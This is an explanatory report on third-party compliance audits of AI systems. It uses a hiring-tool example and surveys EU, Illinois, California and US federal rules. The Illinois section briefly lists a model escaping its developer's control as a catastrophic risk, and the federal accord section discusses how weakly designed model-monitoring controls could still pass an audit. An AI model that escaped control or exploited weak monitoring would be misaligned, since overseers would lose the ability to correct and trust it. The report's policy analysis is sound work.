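# Third-party auditing of AI systems for regulatory compliance

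## What it means to check an AI system against a regulation

In a third-party compliance audit, someone who neither built an AI system nor uses it checks whether the system and the people who run it obey a particular legal rule. Accountants have long audited company books in this way, and state audit offices check whether ministries spend public money lawfully. Lawmakers now require similar audits of some software. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that lets employers use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The European Union requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors with deep access to AI companies' confidential information audit the most capable general-purpose models.

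AI auditing is a young practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews research on AI system audits and reports that fewer than 5% of studies cite an established standard or certification, and that over 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals. Most of the useful vocabulary therefore comes from older kinds of auditing and product testing, and it applies fairly well to AI.

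### An employer with three duties

Suppose an employer buys an AI tool to screen 1,000 job applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. The tool recommends an interview or a rejection for each applicant. Suppose also that the law requires the employer to publish selection rates by sex (the share of each group that passes the screening), notify applicants before the tool assesses them, and keep "adequate human oversight" of the screening.

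The publication duty is numerical. If 120 of 600 men and 60 of 400 women get through, the rates are 20% and 15%, and anyone with the records can redo the division. The notice duty is procedural because it requires one event to happen before another for every applicant. The oversight duty is an open standard because the lawmakers wrote "adequate" and left others to decide what that requires.

Real regulations contain requirements similar to all three. New York City employers must publish selection or scoring rates and impact ratios (each group's rate divided by that of the group selected most often), and must notify candidates 10 business days before using a tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The EU's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to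 people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and "necessary" is about as open to interpretation as "adequate".

### From a legal duty to a signed conclusion

IDI's *Compliance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026), written for state audit offices, defines a compliance audit as an independent assessment of whether some subject matter complies with the rules that govern it. Any such assessment has five parts: a legal duty, a claim, a criterion, evidence and a conclusion.

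The duty is what the law requires, and the compliance claim is the statement that somebody has met it. The claim needs to be narrower than people usually make it. An auditor can check that "between January and June, every applicant whom version 3 of the tool assessed had received notice beforehand," but "our hiring is compliant" is too vague to check. The version and dates matter because software changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

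A criterion is the testable requirement an auditor uses to check whether a duty has been met. For the notice duty, it might be that the employer's mail log shows a message delivered to each applicant before the tool first scored them. Auditors are supposed to set the criteria in advance. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an audit as requiring criteria that exist before it begins. IDI adds that the audited body should have a chance to comment on the criteria before work starts, so that disagreements about them can come up before the results arrive.

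An employer can meet the criterion and still break the law. For example, a notice in a language the applicant cannot read would pass the mail-log test, but a court might still find that the employer had not notified the applicant. The ISO/IEC vocabulary covers whether an object fulfils stated requirements and expressly excludes the concept of compliance. ISO/IEC also note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

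Evidence can be almost anything that bears on the criterion. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs the platform audits, counts data from documents, databases and IT systems, as well as interviews and tests. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a paper on auditing software that contains machine learning, rightly treats technical tests as a way of gathering evidence for a legal assessment, because a test measures a property and someone still has to judge what the measurement implies about compliance with the duty.

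Auditors either check an organization's reported figures or produce their own. IDI gives the example of a tax office that has reported its value-added tax revenues to parliament, where the auditor checks the report. If another office has published nothing usable, the auditor has to measure the revenues directly. Similarly, if the hiring employer has published rates of 20% and 15%, the auditor can test those figures. If it has published nothing, it has already failed the publication duty, and an auditor who wants to know the rates must calculate them from the tool's records.

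The conclusion comes with a stated degree of confidence. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states that the subject does or does not comply with the criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest that it does not comply. Limited assurance is much weaker, even though the two may sound alike to a casual reader, because an auditor who examines little evidence will find few problems. IDI states that no audit can offer absolute assurance, partly because auditors usually examine samples.

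In the EU's platform audits, auditors give each duty a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. Under this rule, an employer in the hiring case with perfect figures and perfect notices but no real oversight would get a negative opinion overall. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance has to explain why.

### Audits and the checks that resemble them

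People use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, but the differences matter for legal purposes. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey from the Center for Democracy and Technology, treats third-party assessment as a family of closely related practices.

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do. The vendor of the screening tool might show that it ranks applications as accurately as experienced recruiters, but that result would have no bearing on whether anyone received a notice. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation running it, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit may use both, and it is a compliance audit when a legal duty, turned into a criterion, determines which measurements are relevant.

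Certification is a formal statement by a third party that an object meets stated requirements. An audit can supply the grounds for a certificate, which the issuer can later suspend or withdraw. Buyers need to check what a certificate covers, because one for the screening tool as the vendor ships it does not cover how this employer uses it.

In an internal review, the organisation's own staff check the system. They can often see more than any outsider and can fix problems as they find them. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that outsiders do not regard such reviews as credible and independent, partly because firms rarely share the results.

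Investigations are conducted by the regulator, the public body that enforces the duty. An investigation may begin with a complaint and can end in a penalty, which an auditor has no power to impose. The regulator may also draw on audit reports. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, notes that the Commission and other authorities can take the platform audits into account in their supervision. In New York, DCWP handles cases of missing audits or notices and refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

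Checks are also classified by who carries them out. ISO/IEC call a check first-party when the person or organisation carrying it out provides the object being checked or is itself that object. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a purchaser, and a third-party check by someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The classification therefore depends on what is being checked. The employer carries out a second-party check when it tests the tool before buying it, but a first-party check when it reviews its own notices and oversight, because the object is then its own conduct.

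Hiring an outsider does not settle the matter either. A consultant who audits on the employer's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, in ISO/IEC's scheme. (More surprisingly, the scheme counts some regulators as second parties, on the ground that they represent the interests of consumers and the public.)

The law does not always require a third-party check. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of the AI Act's high-risk list, which include hiring tools, follow an internal control procedure with no notified body, the outside assessor that an EU member state designates. This is a first-party check, and it results in the provider's own declaration. Verma and colleagues list employment among the fields in which notified bodies evaluate high-risk systems, but the Act provides otherwise.

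### One decision, many decisions, and the organisation

An auditor can look at a single decision, at the system's behaviour over many decisions, or at the procedures of the organisation that runs it. A firm can do well on one of these and badly on another.

One rejected applicant's records show that she received notice two weeks before the tool scored her, and that a recruiter read her application and agreed with the rejection. For this decision, the employer met the notice duty and there was some human oversight. However, her file would not reveal that 30 of the 1,000 applicants never got a notice because the outside jobs board they used failed to pass on their email addresses.

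The duty to publish selection rates cannot arise for a single decision, because a selection rate describes a group. Examining one application therefore cannot show whether 15% is the correct rate for women. The published rates can also be correct even if the tool misreads an applicant's qualifications and rejects her for no good reason.

Procedures raise a different problem, because a written policy may not match what people do. Suppose the employer's policy is that a trained recruiter must review every rejection and may overrule the tool. An auditor who reads the policy and the training records will find them in order, but will then find in the tool's log that the recruiter confirmed all 820 rejections, typically in about four seconds each. Perhaps the tool was right every time, but four seconds is hardly enough to check, and a court could well decide that this was not "adequate" oversight.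 Or suppose the employer has no policy, but one conscientious recruiter reads everything and corrects the tool when it errs. The decisions from this period look good, but nobody knows whether they will still look good after she leaves. The main reason to examine procedures is that an organisation's habits are better evidence of how it will decide next year than its past decisions are.

European rules require separate checks at these levels. Platform audits must include tests of the provider's internal controls and a separate analysis, which also covers algorithmic systems, of whether the provider met each obligation. For AI systems that do go to a notified body, the European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes one examination of the quality management system, which is organisational, and another of the AI system's technical documentation. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction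 error" to assess one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole. They are writing about frontier AI companies, where a model can cause harm inside the firm without reaching the public, but the recruiter's four seconds are a smaller example of the same mistake.

An employer can satisfy one legal duty while failing another. New York's law requires employers to commission an audit, publish the results and send notices on time, but it does not require them to act on a bad result. An employer with very poor results can therefore meet all of those requirements. It is still subject to anti-discrimination law, and the same results may expose it to legal claims.

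### Soundness and completeness

A check can go wrong by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. Computer scientists call a check sound if it rarely or never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts true claims whenever the producer of the claim (here the employer) supplies the right evidence. The difficulty is in having both properties, since an auditor can be perfectly sound by failing everybody or perfectly complete by passing everybody.

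The employer claims that all 1,000 applicants received notice, but thirty did not. The auditor draws 50 applicants at random, looks for each one's notice in the log, and rejects the claim if any are missing. There is about a 21% chance that the sample includes none of the thirty and the auditor accepts the false claim. With a sample of 150, that chance drops below 1%. If the auditor instead keeps the sample at 50 but allows one missing notice to account for imperfect logs, the chance rises to about 55%.

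However, the strict version of the check may well reject a true claim from an employer that notified everyone but lost part of its mail log, which is a reason to be more forgiving. The rejection does not count against completeness, since the employer failed to supply the right evidence, but it is still a bad outcome for the employer.

Financial auditors call these two errors "incorrect acceptance" and "incorrect rejection". *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, treats incorrect rejection mainly as a matter of efficiency. An auditor who wrongly suspects a problem will ordinarily do more work and discover that the books were correct. Incorrect acceptance can make the audit fail, because an auditor who is satisfied has no reason to keep looking.

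The two errors also harm different people. When an auditor wrongly accepts the notice claim, thirty applicants don't get the warning the law promised them, and they are unlikely to find out. Competitors who paid to comply properly are also put at a disadvantage. When an auditor wrongly rejects the claim, the employer and perhaps the vendor face delay, legal fees or the loss of a lawful tool, but they know what has happened and can contest it. The PCAOB's ranking of the two errors is therefore reasonable for hiring audits too, although a small employer may drop a compliant tool rather than pay for a second round of checks.

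A bigger sample does not fix every unsound check. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who confirms the debts that a company has recorded as owed to it. However many the auditor confirms, this does not reveal the unrecorded ones. Similarly, if the jobs board's applicants were never entered in the employer's log, an auditor could inspect every line and find no missing notice.

The oversight duty raises an earlier problem, because no one can tell whether a check accepts false claims of "adequate human oversight" until there is a criterion for what counts as adequate. An auditor might choose "a recruiter opened every rejected application" and test for that without error. The check would be sound and complete for that criterion, but it would still pass the recruiter who spends four seconds on each application.

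## Who produces, validates and audits

Three parties share the work of a compliance audit. The producer builds or uses the AI system and claims that it meets a legal duty. A validator, who had no part in building the system, re-tests the producer's evidence, and an outside auditor judges the claim against the criteria and signs a conclusion. Few laws use exactly these names. Some laws leave out the validator, and some let the producer do all three jobs.

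Following a single claim is the easiest way to see what each party contributes. The employer in the hiring example claims that every applicant whom version 3 of its tool assessed between January and June had received notice beforehand. The claim is false because the 30 people who applied through the outside jobs board never received notice.

### Following one claim

The employer has a legal duty and uses software from a vendor. It sends the notices, runs the tool, keeps the records and writes the claim. It then passes on the claim with its evidence: the list of applicants, the mail log and the tool's record of when it scored each person. The employer must both obey the law and describe its own conduct truthfully. If it admits to 30 missing notices, it has broken the notice duty. Deleting those 30 names from the list before the auditor arrives would be worse, because it would also falsify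 the evidence.

The producer also determines what others will be able to check, usually long before any audit. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logged the cases in which clinicians overrode it, and kept the records an outsider would need to repeat the analysis. Hospital B let clinicians use the model as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah argue that only Hospital A can defend its decision with high confidence. The hiring tool raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the software doesn't record when a recruiter opens and closes an application, nobody can find out later that the recruiter spent four seconds on each one.

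The validator could be an analyst in the employer's risk department or an outside testing firm. It receives the claim, the evidence and enough access to repeat the work. A good validator checks the original records. For the notice claim, it gets the list of applicants directly from the jobs board and compares it with the mail log, because the employer's own list may contain the mistake. This comparison reveals the 30 missing notices. The validator records what it tested, how it did so and what failed, and gives the record to the employer and later to the auditor. It is accountable for the quality of the testing, usually to the employer's management, and makes no promise to the public.

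The employer can now repair its link to the jobs board, but this does not make the original claim true, because a notice sent in July comes after a decision made in March. The employer has to withdraw the claim or narrow it to people who applied directly. It can make a new claim about the months after the repair.

The auditor receives the claim, the underlying evidence and the validator's report, and decides how far to trust the validator. If the validator compared all 1,000 applicants with the mail log, the auditor might repeat 50 of those comparisons from the original records and, if the results match, rely on the validator for the rest. The auditor then judges whether the evidence satisfies the criterion, signs a conclusion and gives a report to the employer and, where the law requires it, to the regulator or the public. The auditor is responsible for having good enough grounds for its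 conclusion, not for the employer's compliance. An auditor who finds and reports 30 missing notices has done its job even though the employer has broken the law.

What happens next is up to the regulator, which may ask questions, investigate, go to court or do nothing.

### Two producers, one duty

The hiring example has two producers, the vendor that built the tool and the employer that uses it. The employer has all three duties (publishing selection rates, giving notice and overseeing the tool), much as employers do under New York City's hiring law. But the vendor holds some of the evidence.

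Suppose the vendor replaced version 3 with version 4 in April and told nobody. The employer's claim about version 3 no longer covers people who applied in May, although anyone reading it would think it did. The employer's mail log has no record of the change, because only the vendor knows when it happened. The vendor's evidence can't replace the employer's either. The vendor may have tested the tool on 50,000 old applications and found equal selection rates for men and women, but this employer's applicants, 600 men and 400 women, are different people applying for different jobs, and the employer may have chosen a different pass mark.

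An employer that relies on a vendor's AI system needs a contract that requires the vendor to provide the version history, warn of changes and answer an auditor's questions. Without these terms, the auditor may be unable to reach reasonable assurance, and the employer receives the poor opinion even if the vendor caused the problem. If the law binds only employers, the regulator can do little about the vendor.

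The EU's AI Act binds both the vendor, which it calls the provider, and the employer, which it calls the deployer. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign competent people to do so. This division is sensible because either firm could be responsible for the recruiter's four-second decisions. The vendor's screen may show only a score and a "confirm" button, or the screen may be fine but the recruiter's manager expects 800 decisions by Friday. An auditor who looks at only one firm may well blame the wrong one.

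Under Article 25 of the Act, an employer that puts its own name on a high-risk tool, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties as well as its own.

### Other ways to divide the work

Srivastava and Sah also propose three roles, with confusingly similar names. The "producers" are engineering, data science and product teams. The "verifiers" are departments such as model risk, internal audit and finance, which check the evidence independently. The "adjudicators" are boards or governance committees, which set the standard of proof and settle conflicts. All three groups work for or govern the same organisation, so the scheme has no outside auditor.

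The adjudicator's job is easiest to see in the paper's decision rule. For a decision D and a body of evidence E, the organisation should act only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D).

Conf(D | E) is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports the decision, and τ(D) is the threshold the adjudicators have chosen, which should be higher when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose the decision is whether to keep using the hiring tool, the threshold is 0.9 and the confidence is 0.8. The employer should then stop, or gather more evidence. But if the board lowers the threshold to 0.75, the employer can keep using the tool even though nobody has learned anything new about it. Srivastava and Sah guard against this by requiring organisations to fix thresholds in advance.

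That is reasonable for a business decision, but it would not be enough for a compliance audit, where the producer's own board should not decide how much evidence is needed to show that the producer obeyed the law. Srivastava and Sah also acknowledge that their framework does not deal with organisations that manipulate the evidence. One countermeasure they mention is verification by people with no stake in keeping the system running, which is a large part of the case for an outside auditor.

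Srivastava and Sah compare the roles they describe with the "three lines of defence" that many large firms use to manage risk. Operational managers form the first line and are responsible for the risks they take. Independent risk and compliance departments form the second, and internal audit forms the third. The comparison is loose, because Srivastava and Sah match the third line with adjudicators, which are boards and committees, but place internal audit among the verifiers.

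Banks have the most developed version of this division of roles for mathematical models, such as those that score loan applicants. In guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have models validated with a degree of independence from the people who develop and use them. Internal audit was supposed to check whether the bank's whole system for managing model risk worked, including whether the validators did their job, but not to repeat their tests. In this report's terms, the first line, which develops and uses the models, is the producer, and the second line, which checks them, is the validator. Internal audit does something like an auditor's work, but it doesn't count as the auditor here because it is part of the bank.

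ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, follows the model of financial auditing and also separates out the jobs of writing the criteria and helping the producer prepare. It writes the criteria itself, so neither the producer nor the auditor can adjust them to suit the case. One firm may help the producer prepare, and a different firm carries out the audit to keep advice separate from auditing. The preparing firm is neither a producer nor a validator in the strict sense, because it gives advice and has no claim of its own to defend.

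None of these schemes settles whether the auditor should be a private firm or a public body. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries to find which arrangement would suit advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical model audits, especially those that require access to a model's internals, because the risk is large, the information is sensitive and AI companies' claims are costly to verify. They think private auditors under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing governance and security, as other industries already do routinely, and at black-box tests, in which the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but not the model's internals.

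On this reasoning, a private auditor is a natural choice for the hiring tool. The worst outcomes are serious for the applicants, but the records are not state secrets and many firms could learn to check them. On the same reasoning, a public body should test whether a frontier model can help somebody build a biological weapon, because even the test questions may be dangerous to share. The drawback is the number of staff required, which Stein and colleagues estimate could reach hundreds of public employees in a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US.

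### When one party does two jobs

Separating the roles costs money, and small firms in particular will want to combine them. The damage depends on which two they combine.

If the producer also validates, the second check tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose the team that built the notice system has a 20% chance of overlooking a fault, such as the missing jobs-board applicants, and a validator working from separate records has the same chance. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both overlook the fault is 4%. But if the validator finds applicants by running the team's own database query, it will overlook whatever the team overlooked, and the chance stays at 20%. This can happen even when the validator is honest and works in another department.

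If the same firm validates and audits, no independent party checks the validation. When the firm, as auditor, repeats 50 of the 1,000 comparisons it made as validator, it has a reason to want the results to match.

Advising a developer creates a similar difficulty for an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, then tests them and issues a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may perform them. Her concern is still fair, because an unfavourable report would mean that the firm's earlier advice was bad.

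A validator can end up in this position without anyone planning it. Suppose the employer's validator runs 200 test applications through the hiring tool and finds that it marks down people with career breaks, most of whom are women. The validator knows more about the fault than anyone else, so the vendor asks for help. Together they adjust the tool until it treats all 200 applications properly. The tool then passes the validator's re-test, which uses the same 200 applications.

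That pass is very weak evidence that the fault is fixed, because the vendor adjusted the tool to those 200 cases. The tool may still mark down a career break that the applicant describes in different words. The validator is also poorly placed to notice, because it will first think of the variations it had in mind during the repair. If it does find that the fault persists, it has to report its own failure.

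Validators should be allowed some contact with repairs, since engineers are unlikely to fix a fault that nobody explains to them. The validator can describe the fault and state what a repaired system should be able to do, while the producer designs the repair. Someone else then tests the result on applications that neither of them has used. If a firm is too small to have a separate tester, using new test applications is still much better than reusing the old ones. The 2011 bank guidance similarly allowed developers and users to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically.

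Auditors face a milder form of the problem when a law calls for them to make recommendations, as the EU's platform rules and Illinois's new AI law do. An auditor who recommends a new procedure one year may have to judge it the next.

### The EU: self-assessment for some systems, outside audits for platforms

The AI Act sets who checks a high-risk system according to the system's purpose. For hiring tools, the provider alone does the checking. Before signing its declaration of conformity, it checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its own technical documentation and confirms that the design process matches that documentation. The same company is therefore the producer, the validator and the closest thing to an auditor. A national market surveillance authority can inspect the documentation later, but the provider does not need its approval before selling the tool.

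The rules are stricter for biometric systems, whose providers may choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the relevant European technical standards. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, is checked against the AI requirements as part of that approval.

The one exception is when police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment. The regulator, in this case the market surveillance authority, then acts as the notified body. This keeps sensitive systems away from private assessors, which fits the reasoning of Stein and colleagues, but the authority may later have to decide whether a system it approved is breaking the law.

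These rules are not yet fully in operation. The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, including hiring tools, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once the duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Notified bodies that neglect their own duties can face the same fines, and few audit laws hold outside assessors liable in this way.

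The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, gives outsiders a much larger role. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's obligations, including those to assess and reduce the risks its services create, and kept any commitments it has made under the Act's codes of conduct.

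The Act also requires each of these companies to have a compliance department that is independent of its operational staff and acts as something close to a validator. The department monitors compliance and organises the company's side of the audit. It does not have to re-test every piece of evidence, so how much it validates depends on the company.

Unless the audit opinion is "positive", the company has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, but it must establish the breach itself and cannot rely on the auditor's opinion alone.

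### Illinois: a yearly audit of frontier developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require developers of the most capable models to hire an outside auditor. Laws in California and New York also regulate these developers, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither has a comparable requirement.

The Illinois law, known during its passage as SB 315, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law concerns catastrophic risk, so an audit under it would not cover a biased hiring tool. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material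 risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. From January 1, 2028, each developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The first auditors will therefore examine frameworks that have only just become compulsory in Illinois.

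The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text (the version that one chamber sends to the other), requires the developer's framework to describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles risks from using models inside the company. The text does not define how dangerous is too dangerous or how good the protections have to be. The developer decides both, and the auditor checks whether it has kept to its framework. The developer therefore writes much of the standard it is audited against, and a company with a modest framework may find it easier to comply than one that has promised more.

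The scheme has all three roles, although the law does not name them. The developer is the producer. Its framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and test protections, and those third parties are validators if they re-test the developer's evidence. The auditor examines the developer's compliance and internal controls. In the engrossed text, the audit covers the section on frameworks, public reports about new models, and truthful statements about risk. A separate section requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the audit clause does not mention that section.

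The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". The bill's definitions do not explain "substantially", and auditors could reasonably disagree about its meaning. Suppose a developer followed its framework for nine models but released a tenth without the risk assessment it had promised. One auditor might call that substantial compliance, while another might think the tenth model was the one that mattered. The EU's platform auditors have less room to weigh successes against failures, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. The Illinois report must describe and explain material deviations, recommend improvements and state the methods used, so a careful reader can look beyond the overall finding. The lead auditor must sign the report.

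Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full version while it offers the model and for five years afterwards.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, by bringing a civil action. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that private citizens cannot sue under the law. According to Levi and colleagues, the penalty for a large developer can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have the audit done or to publish a required document counts as a violation. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company might easily pay that, so the published report could matter more than the penalty,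 particularly if customers, insurers or investors read it.

### California: rules for auditors, no duty to hire one

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide, by January 1, 2028, how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", an official designation for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing a designation. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations must report each year on their standards, methods and any funding changes that affect their independence. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces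 the enacted text, but the summary above it describes a new state commission that appeared only in an earlier version.

The enacted law expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to undergo an audit or engage one of these organisations. Failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability. Its main legal effect on AI companies is in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

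A company that buys an audit under SB 813 gets evidence it can use in court, but not immunity. If a rejected applicant sues an employer, the court can consider the fact that a designated organisation audited the hiring tool, perhaps as a sign that the employer was careful. The applicant can still win by showing that the audit missed something or that the tool changed afterwards. This seems about right for a young profession with few settled methods, though it gives a cautious company less reason to pay for an audit than immunity would.

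AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 uses the same term for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor must give its client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements because the state's accountancy board already supervises them.

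The two laws fill a gap in Illinois's law, which requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but, in its audit clause, sets up no public body to test it. California will have a register and a designation for auditors, but for now it has no general audit requirement that would give those auditors work.

### Washington: a voluntary accord and three proposals

No federal law requires audits of AI systems. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary alternative. Newsday (2026) reported that the government can vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. The government does this testing under rules it has not made public. In September, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates objected to the confidential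 process and asked the President to publish the rules.

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that introduced a role for private auditors. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers of oversight. These are internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The arrangement resembles the one used in banks, with the company's engineers as the producer, the internal team as the validator and the outside assessor as the auditor.

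The wording is weaker than the structure. The internal team's job, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is to ensure that the controls work and "that any issues are remediated", so it can easily end up testing its own repairs. The external auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" by the company. If a company designs its monitoring to catch half of all attempts to misuse a model, and it does, the auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended.

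Desai's main complaint is that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. There is also no penalty for breaking the promise. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". An audit under the accord can therefore establish whether a company's controls match its own plans, but it is not a compliance audit because no legal duty backs it.

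Three proposals in Congress would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Schiff's bill would also require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer with federal evaluators in its offices could still have to give Illinois a report from its own auditor.

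## Turning a legal duty into a testable criterion

An Illinois auditor must decide what "substantially complied" means, and a hiring auditor must decide what makes oversight "adequate". Both need to replace a word in a statute with something they can check. To do this, an auditor reads the duty, defines its scope, chooses a property to measure, sets a threshold and specifies what evidence would count.

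*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act becomes more specific in stages. Lawmakers write duties in general terms so that they cover many situations. Implementing acts and technical standards then spell out what the duties mean for particular technologies, and engineers turn these details into software requirements and tests. People interpret the law at every stage, so even a correctly performed test can check for something the lawmakers didn't require.

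### The three hiring duties, step by step

Under the notice duty, the employer must notify applicants before the tool assesses them. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as assessing. Suppose a CV arrives at 9:00 and the tool immediately extracts a list of skills from it. The employer sends the notice at 9:05, and the tool calculates a score at midnight. If extracting skills is part of assessing, the notice was late. The auditor can't determine this from the log and has to work it out from the wording and purpose of the law.

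The scope covers the people, the version of the tool and the period. Here the claim already specifies version 3 and January to June, and the applicants must include those from the outside jobs board, because the tool scored them too. Scope can also depend on geography. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is used in the EU. A company in Boston that screens candidates for a job in Dublin should therefore expect the Act to apply.

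The property to measure is the time from when an applicant receives the notice to when the tool first scores her. The threshold for every applicant is more than zero or, under New York's rule, at least 10 business days. The evidence is the mail server's delivery record, the tool's log and the jobs board's own list of applicants. An auditor who tolerates one missing notice in a sample of 50 is choosing how much error to accept in the test. The threshold doesn't change, because the law still requires a notice for everyone.

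To test compliance with the duty to publish selection rates, an auditor must first decide whom to count. Suppose 400 women applied, 40 withdrew before the tool scored them, and 60 were selected. The rate for women is 60 out of 400, or 15%, if those who withdrew count as applicants, and 60 out of 360, or 16.7%, if they don't. Both calculations are correct, so the auditor must decide which one the law requires and count men the same way. The threshold is that the published rate matches the recalculated one to the same number of decimal places. This tests accuracy, not fairness, so rates of 20% and 15% can pass even though their impact ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule (a rough American test for discrimination). The evidence is the tool's records and a dated copy of the web page where the rates were published.

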